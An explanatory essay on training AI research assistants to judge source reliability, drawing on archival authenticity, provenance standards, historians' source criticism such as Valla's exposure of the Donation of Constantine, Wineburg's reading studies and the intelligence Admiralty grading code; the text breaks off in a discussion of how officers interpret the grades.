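# Can AI Models Be Trained to Grade Source Reliability as Historians Do?

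## What grading a source means

Grading a source means deciding how far to trust a document, witness or report. Historians do this through source criticism, in which they establish what a source is and then how far to rely on it for the question they are studying. Intelligence services have their own procedure and record the result as a short code. AI research assistants, which search for documents, read them and write an answer with citations, face the same task whenever their sources disagree. Some researchers now propose using the older procedures as tests and training targets for these systems.

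Suppose a user asks whether scientists have ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The assistant finds the claim that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based in three places: a page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a newspaper article, and a social media post. The post is hypothetical, but the page and the article are real. According to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, the CDC added the claim to a vaccine safety page on 19 November 2025, and autism researchers objected that the new text was wrong. In the Los Angeles Times (2025), a spokesman for the federal health department defended the change, promising "gold standard, evidence-based science". Sean O'Leary, who chairs the infectious disease committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said in the same article that he no longer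 knew whether to trust information from the CDC.

The assistant has to decide what to believe and what to tell the user. If it counts sources, it will accept the claim, because three sources support it and none contradict it. If it ranks publishers by standing, it will also accept the claim, because a national health agency normally ranks near the top. Both methods give the wrong answer, and explaining why requires distinguishing the different things "reliable" can mean.

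### Four judgements in the word "reliable"

The CDC page was a genuine document, a property archivists call authenticity. *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector*, a lecture from InterPARES, an international project on preserving digital records, defines authenticity as "the trustworthiness of the record as a record", meaning that the record is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. Establishing this requires evidence of the record's identity (who wrote it, to whom, when and in what matter) and its integrity (that the message is unaltered). The lecture treats reliability separately, as the record's "ability to stand for the facts it is about", which depends on how complete the record is, how competent its author was and how closely its creation was controlled.

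Everyday speech merges authenticity and reliability. The Society of American Archivists' glossary entry *authenticity* warns that authenticity alone does not make a record's content reliable, and cites a distinction between diplomatic, legal and historical authenticity. A diplomatically authentic document follows the practice of its time and place and bears the signature of the competent person. A legally authentic one has a public authority's guarantee. A historically authentic one attests to events that took place or to information that is true. An official web page can therefore be genuine without being historically authentic. Historians make a similar distinction between external criticism, which tests whether a document is what it claims to be, and internal criticism, which tests what a genuine document is worth as evidence.

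Intelligence analysts call an author's or publisher's track record of being right "source reliability". They grade it with the letter in the Admiralty code, a two-character grade such as B2. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) lists the signals that human experts use to judge news outlets, including ownership, funding, known biases and earlier failed fact-checks. Because a track record is an average over past claims, it can mislead when an institution's management or politics changes, which was O'Leary's worry about the CDC.

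Language models already have something like a ranking of publishers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or event, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to fictional government offices, newspapers, private persons or social media users, and measured how much each attribution changed the probability of the model's answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Even when offered a "Can't be answered" option, most models chose one of the two values in most cases, although nothing in the tables showed which was right. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The ranking is a sensible default when a reader knows only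 the type of source, as in this experiment, where the conflicting values were equally plausible by design. In the vaccine case, the reader can also consult a large body of research, and the default favours the wrong source.

That research bears on a different judgement, which is how likely a particular claim is to be true. Analysts call this information credibility, record it as the number in the two-character grade, and judge it mainly by how well the claim fits other evidence. Knowing how careful a source is doesn't settle whether it is right on a given point. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a related distinction from the psychology of testimony, between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about whether the content is internally consistent. It reports that, in over a million trials, six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation, such as an impossibly narrow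 confidence interval, but treated them as valid when combining several sources.

The last judgement is whether the source is good enough for the purpose. The CDC page is about the best possible evidence of what the CDC told the public in November 2025, but it is poor evidence on the causes of autism. Whether a source is good enough also depends on the reader. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate in its wording and still rest on a source its reader would not accept, and that a public service that cites such material risks its institution's standing.

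An assistant that kept these judgements separate could give a useful answer in the vaccine case, with details that a single "reliability" score cannot convey. It would report that the agency did publish the statement, that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and that researchers in the field reject the new wording.

### Three meanings of provenance

The claim would deserve more belief if the three places where it appears were independent, but the newspaper was reporting on the CDC's page, and the writer of the post presumably took the claim from one or the other. To work out which sources depend on others, an assistant needs provenance, a term with several technical meanings.

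To archivists, provenance is a document's origin. InterPARES Trust's *provenance* defines it by the relationships between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them, and cites an older glossary that adds custody and ownership. In this sense, the page's provenance is the CDC.

Provenance can also mean the route a claim travelled. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a document from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance broadly enough to cover this, as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. Here the route leads from the CDC to the newspaper and the post, so the three copies have one origin. The newspaper confirms that the agency published the sentence but adds no evidence that the sentence is true. Corroboration requires sources that did not get the claim from one another or from a common origin.

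In computing, provenance often means a technical record attached to a file. The best-known standard comes from C2PA (2025), a coalition of technology and media organisations. Its "Content Credential" is a signed record of how an image, video or document came about. A cryptographic link ties the record to the file, and any change to the file invalidates the credential. A valid credential shows only that the provenance information is well-formed, free from tampering, and signed by someone on a list of trusted signers. C2PA states explicitly that the credential does not judge whether that information is true. A valid signature on the CDC page would confirm the publisher but would not answer the medical question.

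Signatures solve a problem that careful reading cannot. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates claimed provenance (the origin stated in a text), role-based provenance (the position a message occupies in a conversation, such as a tool's output) and authenticated provenance, which rests on something outside the text. Suppose a forger can write anything the model reads, and so can make a forged message look exactly like a genuine one. Both origins then produce texts with the same probabilities. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest achievable error rate in telling them apart is (1 − *TV*)/2, where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0, the error rate is 1/2, the same as guessing. Adding a code that depends on a secret key, which software checks outside the text,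 moves the distance towards 1 and the error rate towards 0.

In source criticism, historians examine where a document came from and how its claims were passed along. The question is whether models can learn to do both. File signatures can provide evidence of origin, much as wax seals once did.

### How a research assistant works

A research assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This stage, called pre-training, leaves the model with broad information, including impressions of well-known publishers, but no record of which document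 each piece came from.

Developers then build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with web access and other components. In a research assistant, the important addition is retrieval. Software runs a search, selects passages and places them in the model's input next to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and they adopted it largely because models that answer from their weights alone often invent facts.

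AI systems that retrieve documents also take in the errors those documents contain. Schlichtkrull observes that developers do not usually expect these systems to distrust what they retrieve, and describes a popular chatbot that denied war crimes after drawing on Syrian state news.

Citations help less than they might seem to. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists five conditions that current systems often conflate: a citation is present, the source is relevant, the source supports the claim, the source contradicts it, or the answer leaves out evidence. An assistant that repeated the CDC's sentence and linked to the CDC's page would do well on presence, relevance and support, but its answer would mislead by omission.

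### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting changes only the model's input. A prompt might tell the model to check who owns a website before relying on it, or the system might supply that background itself. Schlichtkrull tried supplying short notes on each outlet's ownership, funding and record. Models gave better answers with the notes on twenty questions about controversial subjects or known misinformation, each accompanied by two web documents that disagreed. The evaluators were eleven researchers from neighbouring fields, so the result is promising but not a firm measurement. Prompting takes little effort, but it works only while the instruction or notes are present.

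Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples that each pair an input with the desired output. This changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour persists without reminders in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the models they tested because these stopped favouring a more credible source when a less credible one repeated its claim. Their method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

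Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out the desired answer. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of correctness. Training gives the model no incentive to learn anything the reward fails to measure. If raters favour answers that look well referenced, training will produce answers that look that way, whether or not the model judges the references soundly.

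All the training methods need a target, meaning a label, score or reward for the model to match or increase. In source criticism, a target is easy to find for a task like dating a charter, since an archivist may know the date, but hard to find for one like judging a newspaper's trustworthiness.

### Two questions in one

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Results from less formal tests can be hard to reconcile, as two reports from August 2026 show. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a trial by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots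 mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Two days earlier, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them.

The two findings are compatible because the tests used different claims. But both tests measured only the final answer. A chatbot can reject a falsehood because it weighed the sources, because it retrieved a fact-check, or because the correction was in its training data, and only the first is source criticism.

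Whether models can learn to grade sources as historians do depends partly on whether anybody can state the frameworks of historians and analysts precisely enough for scoring. That requires competent graders to reach the same verdict on the same document, or at least to agree on where they may differ. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), an experiment on how models that read images respond to news brands, is suitably cautious about this. It compares the models with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and treats a match only as agreement with one professional standard, which is itself contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A model trained on those ratings would learn to agree with the raters, and the value of that agreement depends on how good the raters are.

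The other question is whether models can learn to meet such a score on sources they have not seen. A model could memorise the grades of several thousand outlets and do very well on a benchmark about them, yet fail on a website that opened last week. It would also have missed the change at the CDC, where the page was new but the publisher was familiar. Schuster and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because their fine-tuned models kept most of their preferences for types of source that were absent from the training examples. However, those sources were invented names, with no owner to look up and no past articles to check. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can carry over to new cases, but not that a model can investigate an unfamiliar source, which is harder and takes up most of historians' effort.

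## How historians test a document

Historians have had written procedures for investigating an unfamiliar source since the nineteenth century. Ernst Bernheim published a German manual in 1889, and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos published a French one in 1898. According to *Seeing History*, Langlois and Seignobos complained that recent rivals offered little beyond "the most obvious and commonplace truisms". Their own book ran to 350 pages and covered external criticism and then internal criticism. *From Reliable Sources*, a more recent textbook by Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, keeps roughly that order, beginning with a document's genealogy, genesis and originality and ending with the competence and trustworthiness of the person who observed the events.

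### Where the document came from

Historians begin external criticism by asking who wrote the document, when and where. A signature suggests who the author was but does not prove it. In the nineteenth century, the forger Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine.

Langlois and Seignobos tell historians to look first at the document's own features when checking or supplying an author's name. Handwriting sets a latest possible date for the text. A poem attributed to Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221, could not be his if it appeared in an eleventh-century manuscript. Many forgers give themselves away by using a modern word. Official documents follow set formulas, so a charter attributed to the Merovingian kings of early medieval France must be spurious if it lacks the formulas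 found in genuine ones. Events in the text also narrow the date, because the author wrote after the latest event he knew of and before the next one he would have mentioned had he known of it.

The historian then searches other sources for quotations from the document and information about its author. Finding none can also be evidence. If nobody quoted a supposed Merovingian charter before the seventeenth century, and the only person who ever saw it was a scholar convicted of fraud, it is probably a modern forgery.

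Historians next examine how the text was transmitted, because many old texts survive only as copies. Suppose twenty copies survive, and eighteen have one wording of a sentence while two have another. The historian can't rely on the majority without knowing how the copies are related. Seventeen of the eighteen may descend from the remaining one, in which case they add no independent evidence for its wording. Shared mistakes reveal descent, since scribes who work separately do not make the same mistakes in the same places. Editors use these mistakes to draw a family tree of the copies, called a stemma, and disregard any copy whose parent survives. A copy's age is a poor guide to its reliability, since a sixteenth-century copy of a good lost manuscript can be more reliable than a careless copy from the twelfth century.

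The same reasoning applies to authors who borrow from others. The ninth-century writer Einhard took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. Three chroniclers who agree about an event count as one witness if two of them copied the third.

Historians can also be too suspicious. The French scholar Jean Hardouin attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and Langlois and Seignobos thought him as ridiculous as Chasles.

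### What the author knew and wanted

A genuine document can still be wrong. In internal criticism, historians first establish what the author meant, then ask whether he believed it and whether he was in a position to know. Langlois and Seignobos insisted on doing this for each statement separately, because one document usually mixes true statements with false ones. In a deed of sale, the historian checks the date, the place, the seller, the buyer and the price one at a time. Louis Gottschalk laid down the same rule in a later American manual, where he treated an author's general credibility as a starting probability but still required each detail to be examined separately.

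Some of the questions concern motive. Historians ask whether the author stood to gain from a false statement, favoured a party, town or religious order, wanted to look important, or was improving a story. Custom sometimes obliges a writer to record that proper procedure was followed when it was not, so a signature at the foot of a report does not show that the signatory attended the meeting. The historian has to work out what the author thought was in his interest, which may differ from what a modern reader would think in his place. Charles IX of France, for example, said that he had organised the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572. Langlois and Seignobos took this for a false boast, although confessions usually deserve belief.

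Historians also ask whether a writer had the access and competence to report an event. A junior official cannot report what a secret council said, and a soldier in the middle of a battle sees little of it. The date of writing matters too, because people who write years later confuse one memory with another. Langlois and Seignobos therefore treated memoirs with special distrust, although memoirs look like eyewitness testimony. A report also becomes more distant from the event with each person it passes through. Even a general who describes his own battle relies largely on what his officers told him. The historian has to trace such a report back to the first observer, but often cannot.

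Some statements are fairly safe to believe even in a bad source, including those that damage the author's own case, facts that his readers could easily have checked, and details that he mentions in passing. Gottschalk's example was an advertisement saying that "A and B Coffee" was on sale at any reliable grocer's for fifty cents a pound. A historian might doubt all of it except that the brand existed.

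### Comparing witnesses

Langlois and Seignobos held that one person's statement never establishes a fact, however honest the person. The historian should write only "Thucydides states", without presenting the statement as fact. When several statements agree, the historian must first find out whether they are independent. The newspaper article and the social media post about the CDC's vaccine page would fail this test of independence.

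When two accounts agree closely, historians suspect that they share a source, because two people who watched the same event never describe the same details in the same order. If the accounts agree on a few points but otherwise differ, they are much stronger evidence for those points. Even separate observers may share an interest or a prejudice, so the best witnesses belong to different groups and wrote under different conditions.

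When statements conflict, the historian goes back to the criticism of each one, prefers the sounder, and draws no conclusion if both are suspect. The historian does not settle on a midpoint, because it can be wrong even when one of the statements is right, as when one witness says that two and two make four and another says five.

The procedure produces a list of statements, each labelled by how probable it is, from worthless through suspect to very probably true. Langlois and Seignobos allowed only one final result, which is that a statement is void if the person who made it could not have known the fact.

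### The Donation of Constantine

For centuries popes relied on a decree in which the early fourth-century emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I the city of Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces. In the introduction to his edition, *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), Christopher Coleman counts at least ten popes who cited the decree and reports that almost everybody believed in it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery in 1440. Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier, but it was Valla's fuller and better-written treatise that convinced people.

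Valla used several kinds of evidence, including how the decree was passed down. He read it in Gratian's *Decretum*, a medieval collection of church law, where it is labeled *palea*, a mark for material that other people added later. Gratian's authority therefore did not support the decree.

Another kind was anachronism. According to its heading in the *Decretum*, Constantine issued the decree on the fourth day after his baptism. The text ranks the bishop of Rome above four other great bishoprics, including Constantinople. Later, the emperor announces that he will build a city bearing his name in the "province of Byzantia". The author thus gave Constantinople a bishop while also saying that Constantine had yet to build the city.

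The document's wording was also wrong. Constantine claims to have acted with "all our satraps" and the senate, but satraps governed provinces of the Persian empire, and Valla ridiculed the idea that a Roman emperor had any. Coleman credits him with the first effective use of this method, in which scholars compare how writers of different periods used a word.

Valla also argued from silence and from motive. A ruler who gave away half his empire would have left traces of the handover, such as papal governors or coins in the popes' names, and there were none. A conqueror with sons to provide for was also unlikely to give away so much.

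Valla had a motive of his own, because he was secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was then in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over Italian territory. Under the manuals' rules, that is a reason to check each of his statements. Most of them pass, because they rest on a text that his opponents could read.

Later scholars wanted to know when and where the forger worked. The legend behind the decree was circulating in Rome by the late sixth century, and the oldest known manuscript belongs to a French collection whose documents date from the last years of the eighth century, so the forger probably worked between the two. Paul Scheffer-Boichorst, a German historian, narrowed the range by finding words and phrases typical of eighth-century Italian documents, some of them apparently peculiar to the papal writing office under Stephen II and Paul I. One was "satraps", used for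 Roman officials, which had already ruled out the fourth century. One passage also closely resembles a letter that Paul I sent in 757. Coleman concludes that the decree most probably came from the papal office between 757 and 767. He does not take the French manuscript as evidence of a French origin, because France led Europe in learning at the time and its scribes copied a great deal.

Coleman calls Valla's techniques internal criticism because the evidence lies inside the text. Most of this work is external criticism as the manuals define it, because it was meant to establish whether the document was genuine.

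### The same document, another question

The Donation is excellent evidence of what somebody close to the papal court wanted in the middle of the eighth century, though it is worthless as evidence of what Constantine gave to Sylvester. The popes were then breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople and taking over his powers in Italy without a legal basis. This explains why the forger wrote so much about the imperial palace, the imperial regalia and the rank of the Roman clergy.

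The value of a genuine document also depends on the question, as it did with the CDC page. Vridar's *Historical Research* (2022), a blog article, borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Day, an Inquisition document that historians use as a primary source for the daily lives of Catalan peasants in the early fourteenth century. Inquisitors were looking for heresy, so a historian would be wary of what they wrote about it, but they had much less reason to distort what people ate or where they slept.

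### Historians and students with the same documents

Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist, studied how historians read in practice, rather than how the manuals say they should. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), he describes asking eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading eight texts about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775, and to rank the texts by trustworthiness. The texts included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. Half of the historians specialised in American history, and the others included a medievalist and an expert on Japan. The students' average admission test scores were well above the national figure for college applicants.

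In *Historical Problem Solving*, his fuller report of the same study, Wineburg identified three habits that set the historians apart. Sourcing means looking at who wrote a document before reading it. The historians did this 98% of the time and the students 31%. Corroboration means checking one document against another. The students rarely did this; they looked for the right answer and became flustered when accounts conflicted. Contextualisation means placing a document in the circumstances of its time.

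The historians and students disagreed most clearly about the textbook passage. It describes American farmers who "stood their ground" before the English fired. The historians ranked it last for trustworthiness, below the novel, because the eyewitnesses on both sides contradict it. One student with perfect grades ranked it first and thought it was "just reporting the facts". No student remarked that the passage first calls the colonists "embattled farmers", then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally patriots.

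Knowledge of the period does not explain the gap between the historians and the students. Two of the students identified more names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians did. The medievalist identified only a third of them. Yet he saw at once that a colonial leader's letter about the battle professed loyalty to the king and blamed the king's government in order to win over English opinion.

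The historians had more trouble putting words in context. Like anyone else, historians can read present-day assumptions into a document. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale College, wrote in his diary that the British commander believed "the peasants" had fired first. The expert on Japan took the word as a sign of class prejudice. Wineburg points out that in 1775 it could also mean a person who worked the land, and that we can't tell from dictionaries which sense Stiles intended.

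The study was small, with sixteen readers and one battle, and the two groups differed in age and education as well as in training. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, partially repeated it with teachers in place of the historians, and their main findings were about what the participants could not do. Teaching history apparently does not automatically give someone the ability to test a document as historians do.

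### Historians and fact checkers on the web

Wineburg later tested how historians judged websites and expected them to do well. "Historians sleuth for a living," he told Stanford News (2017). In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten historians, who had doctorates and taught at universities or colleges, with ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates. Participants worked on live websites, could search freely and talked aloud throughout.

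For one task, participants judged articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used minimumwage.com, which presents itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both the site and the institute. In the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California.

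| Task and measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's site: average score out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| College's site: time before leaving the first page* | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Academy's site: average score out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| minimumwage.com: average score out of 4, before a hint | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| minimumwage.com: time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
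| minimumwage.com: share who found the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Lawsuit: average score out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to find the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

*Two historians and nine undergraduates never left the page.

Every fact checker preferred the Academy, while half of the historians made no clear choice and 60% of the students chose the College. The fact checkers glanced at a page, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what others said about the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before he looked the organisation up, and returned more than a minute later knowing what to look for.

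Most of the historians judged the College's website only by what they found on it. Seven of the ten commented on the article's references, and several took citations of real journals as a sign that it was trustworthy. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes the explanation that scholarly publishing has overlapping safeguards that keep citations honest, while an unfamiliar website has none. In the lawsuit task, one historian also followed professional habit and went to the primary source. He spent nearly three minutes in the original court brief but never found the funder, because the brief does not mention it.

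The lawsuit task is the exception on speed because the students were the quickest. But many of them took the funder's name from a partisan site and stopped there, whereas the fact checkers confirmed it in an established newspaper. Wineburg and McGrew report a significant difference on this task only between fact checkers and students.

Historians checked the author 98% of the time in Wineburg's 1991 study, but historians who looked at the College's website missed who was behind it. In the 1991 study, sourcing meant reading the attribution, and Wineburg had supplied correct ones. The attribution on the College's site was misleading, and the historians read the doctor's name and official title and believed them. Langlois and Seignobos had warned against this in their manual and told historians to gather outside evidence about an author as well. The fact checkers followed that advice more closely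 than most of the historians did.

The study is small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that other websites might have given different results and that everyone would have done better with an hour for each task. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact checkers did. Lateral reading can also be taught. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) built lessons on it into an online college nutrition course, and the students used it more often afterwards.

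The result is a reason for anyone training or testing an AI research assistant to adopt the historians' method, but not every historian's verdict. Fact checkers are the better example to follow when judging an unknown publisher on the web. The right judge of a medieval charter is a historian who knows the charters of that period. A historian of modern Japan may judge it little better than an educated amateur would.

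### Can the method become a set of rules?

Wineburg calls historians "uncharacteristically tight-lipped" about how they detect bias. He cites one handbook author who attributes the skill to a "sort of sixth sense". Historians agree on general principles, such as preferring independent witnesses, but they have no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough to prove a claim.

Some think a document's reliability can't be reduced to a single grade or score. *Evidence Explained*, a guide to citing historical sources, warns researchers against labelling a document simply reliable or unreliable, giving pieces of information numerical values and adding them up, and counting how often a claim appears. The case for this view is strong, because a document's worth depends on the question and on its relation to other documents, and a simple sum ignores both.

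Short rules can also lose the conditions that made the longer ones sound. Howell and Prevenier condense the manuals of Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos into seven rules. Under one, historians may consider an event proved if all the sources agree. Under another, they may trust an entire source if outside authorities confirm parts of it and the rest can't be checked. Langlois and Seignobos argued at length against both. They accepted agreement only between independent observations and refused to judge any document as a whole. An AI system that learned the seven rules would make mistakes that their manual was meant to prevent.

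Langlois and Seignobos nevertheless believed in explicit rules. They argued that people lie and make mistakes for much the same reasons everywhere, so historians can use one list of questions for every document. They compared criticism to fencing, where a movement takes far longer to describe than to perform. A beginner works through the list slowly, but after enough practice the questions come to mind unprompted. On this account, the "sixth sense" is a habit that a teacher can break down into steps again.

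Philosophers have proposed more formal versions. In a 1984 book, C. Behan McCullagh analysed inferences such as how to read the letters V.S.L.M. on a Roman tombstone. In thousands of inscriptions, these letters stand for a Latin phrase about fulfilling a vow. If they have that meaning in 98% of such inscriptions, and the historian is 90% sure of having read the worn letters correctly, McCullagh multiplies the two figures to get a probability of about 88% that the phrase is on this tombstone.

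Aviezer Tucker, in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), argued that historians already reason in the manner of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They ask how probable the evidence would be under each rival explanation. For a suspected forgery, the rule is:

odds of forgery after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if forged ÷ probability of the evidence if genuine)

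The word "satraps" in the Donation would be very surprising in a decree of Constantine's but fairly ordinary in a papal document of the 750s. The fraction is therefore large, and even a reader who was at first very confident that the decree was genuine should abandon that belief. The same method works for several witnesses if the calculation allows for copying.

The numbers are hard to find. Scholars can count how often a word occurs in dated documents from a papal office, but not how often kings falsely boast of massacres. Two historians who disagree about Charles IX could each enter their own estimate and get their own opinion back as a number. A Bayesian can answer that historians rely on such estimates anyway, and that writing them down at least shows where two people disagree.

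That answer is fair, and the warnings in *Evidence Explained* weaken Tucker's position less than they seem to. They warn against adding up points and counting repetitions, and a proper Bayesian calculation does neither. The remaining disagreement is about how to weight the evidence. Historians can state the questions in advance, and for some of them, such as when a scribe wrote or who copied whom, they can often check the answer. They usually can't check their answers about an author's motives, and on that question two competent historians may follow the same rules and still reach different grades.

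## The Admiralty code and how consistently people apply it

Intelligence services grade sources on a shared scale rather than leaving each reader to judge them, because the person reading a report has often never met its source. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the two-character Admiralty code during the Second World War, and the US Army and NATO adopted it. They apply it to raw intelligence, such as an informant's message or an intercepted signal, which is unverified and often incomplete.

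### The two scales

Icard (2024) sets out NATO's definitions in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*. In shortened form, the scale for source reliability is:

| Letter | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; always reliable in the past |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
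| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

The scale for information credibility is:

| Number | Label | Definition |
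|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed; possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
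| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

The Admiralty code's letter grade combines a source's track record with its authenticity, trustworthiness and competence. Historians examine the last three separately. A dispatch forged in an honest general's name and a genuine dispatch from a dishonest general could both get a low grade, and the reader would not know which problem the grader had found.

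Some of the grades are also hard to tell apart. Sources graded C and D have both given valid information before, and differ only in how much doubt the grader feels. A claim about a subject on which there is no other information fits the definition of a 4, but also seems to fit a 6.

F and 6 come last on their scales, but they are not the lowest grades. An E means that past experience with a source has been bad, and an F means that there has been none. A website that has published made-up stories for years deserves an E, and one that opened last week deserves an F until somebody has checked it. A reader who took F to be worse than E would trust the first website over the second. Likewise, a 5 means that other evidence counts against the report, and a 6 means that the grader has nothing to compare it with.

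### A5, E1 and B2

Suppose an informant with a perfect record reports that a warship has sailed, but aerial photographs from the same morning show it in harbour. The grader writes A5. The source keeps its A because one contradicted report does not undo a long record, and the report gets a 5 for low credibility because it conflicts with the photographs. The informant may have been mistaken or deceived, or the ship in the photographs may be a decoy. The A5 tells a reader that there is a conflict to look into. The CDC's claim about vaccines might similarly have received an A5 or a B5.

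E1 is the reverse of A5. For example, a man who has sold invented stories reports that a train carrying tanks has passed through a town. Two observers who know neither him nor each other report the same train. The claim is probably true, but the reader believes it because of the two observers, and the man's own report adds very little.

A grader uses B2 when a source who is usually right reports something plausible that nobody has confirmed. Much everyday intelligence fits this description, so B2 is often correct. It is also a safe choice for a grader who has not thought very hard. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, called it an "accountability sweet spot" in 2019, because it lets a grader present the information as valuable without sounding overconfident.

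In each case, one person assigns the grade and another interprets it. Psychologists call these stages encoding and decoding, and errors can occur at both. The second person is often an analyst who receives only the report and the code. An A3 means that the grader judged the source completely reliable and the report possibly true, but it doesn't include the reasons for either grade.

### How people assign the grades

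The best-known evidence on how people assign grades comes from US Army field exercises, which Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Icard counts 695 pairs of grades in their data, and in 608 of them the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone accounted for 518. More than half of the 36 possible codes never appeared, including A5 and E1.

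Officers who graded well would also produce some clustering on the diagonal, because good sources are right more often than bad ones. But some of the gaps are suspicious. No officer in the exercises gave A4 or A6, although under the definitions above, a completely reliable source who reports something new, on which there is no other information, should get one of those codes.

The officers may have been choosing the number to match the letter. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility, but not the other way round, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who ran their own experiments on the code. That makes sense, because a grader in the field may know the informant well but have no way to check the story.

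In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports, then compared their grades with the school's official answers. The officers differed from the official answers about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow chart of simple questions made no difference.

The flow chart's failure casts doubt on teaching source criticism as a list of steps, as Langlois and Seignobos did. It may mean only that simple questions cannot make up for vague definitions, or that one chart cannot replace long practice. The school's solution was also an opinion, because an instructor choosing between a 4 and a 6 used the same definitions as everyone else.

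### How people interpret the grades

The fullest study of how people interpret the scales is Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The participants were 37 US Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had already used the scales at work. The captains could consult the field manual during the main tasks, which they repeated two weeks later. At the time, the army called the number "accuracy", which meant the same as NATO's "credibility".

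In one task, the officers saw one half of a code and estimated how likely each grade was for the other half. Ten treated the scales as independent and gave every grade a one-in-six chance. The other 27 expected the halves to match, so that a C suggested a 3. Most of these officers also treated F as a bad grade rather than a neutral one. When the source had an F, their average estimate for a 5 was more than twice their estimate for a 1. Intelligence professionals in experiments by David Mandel and colleagues (2023) made a different mistake. According to Icard, they placed F and 6 between the good grades and the bad ones.

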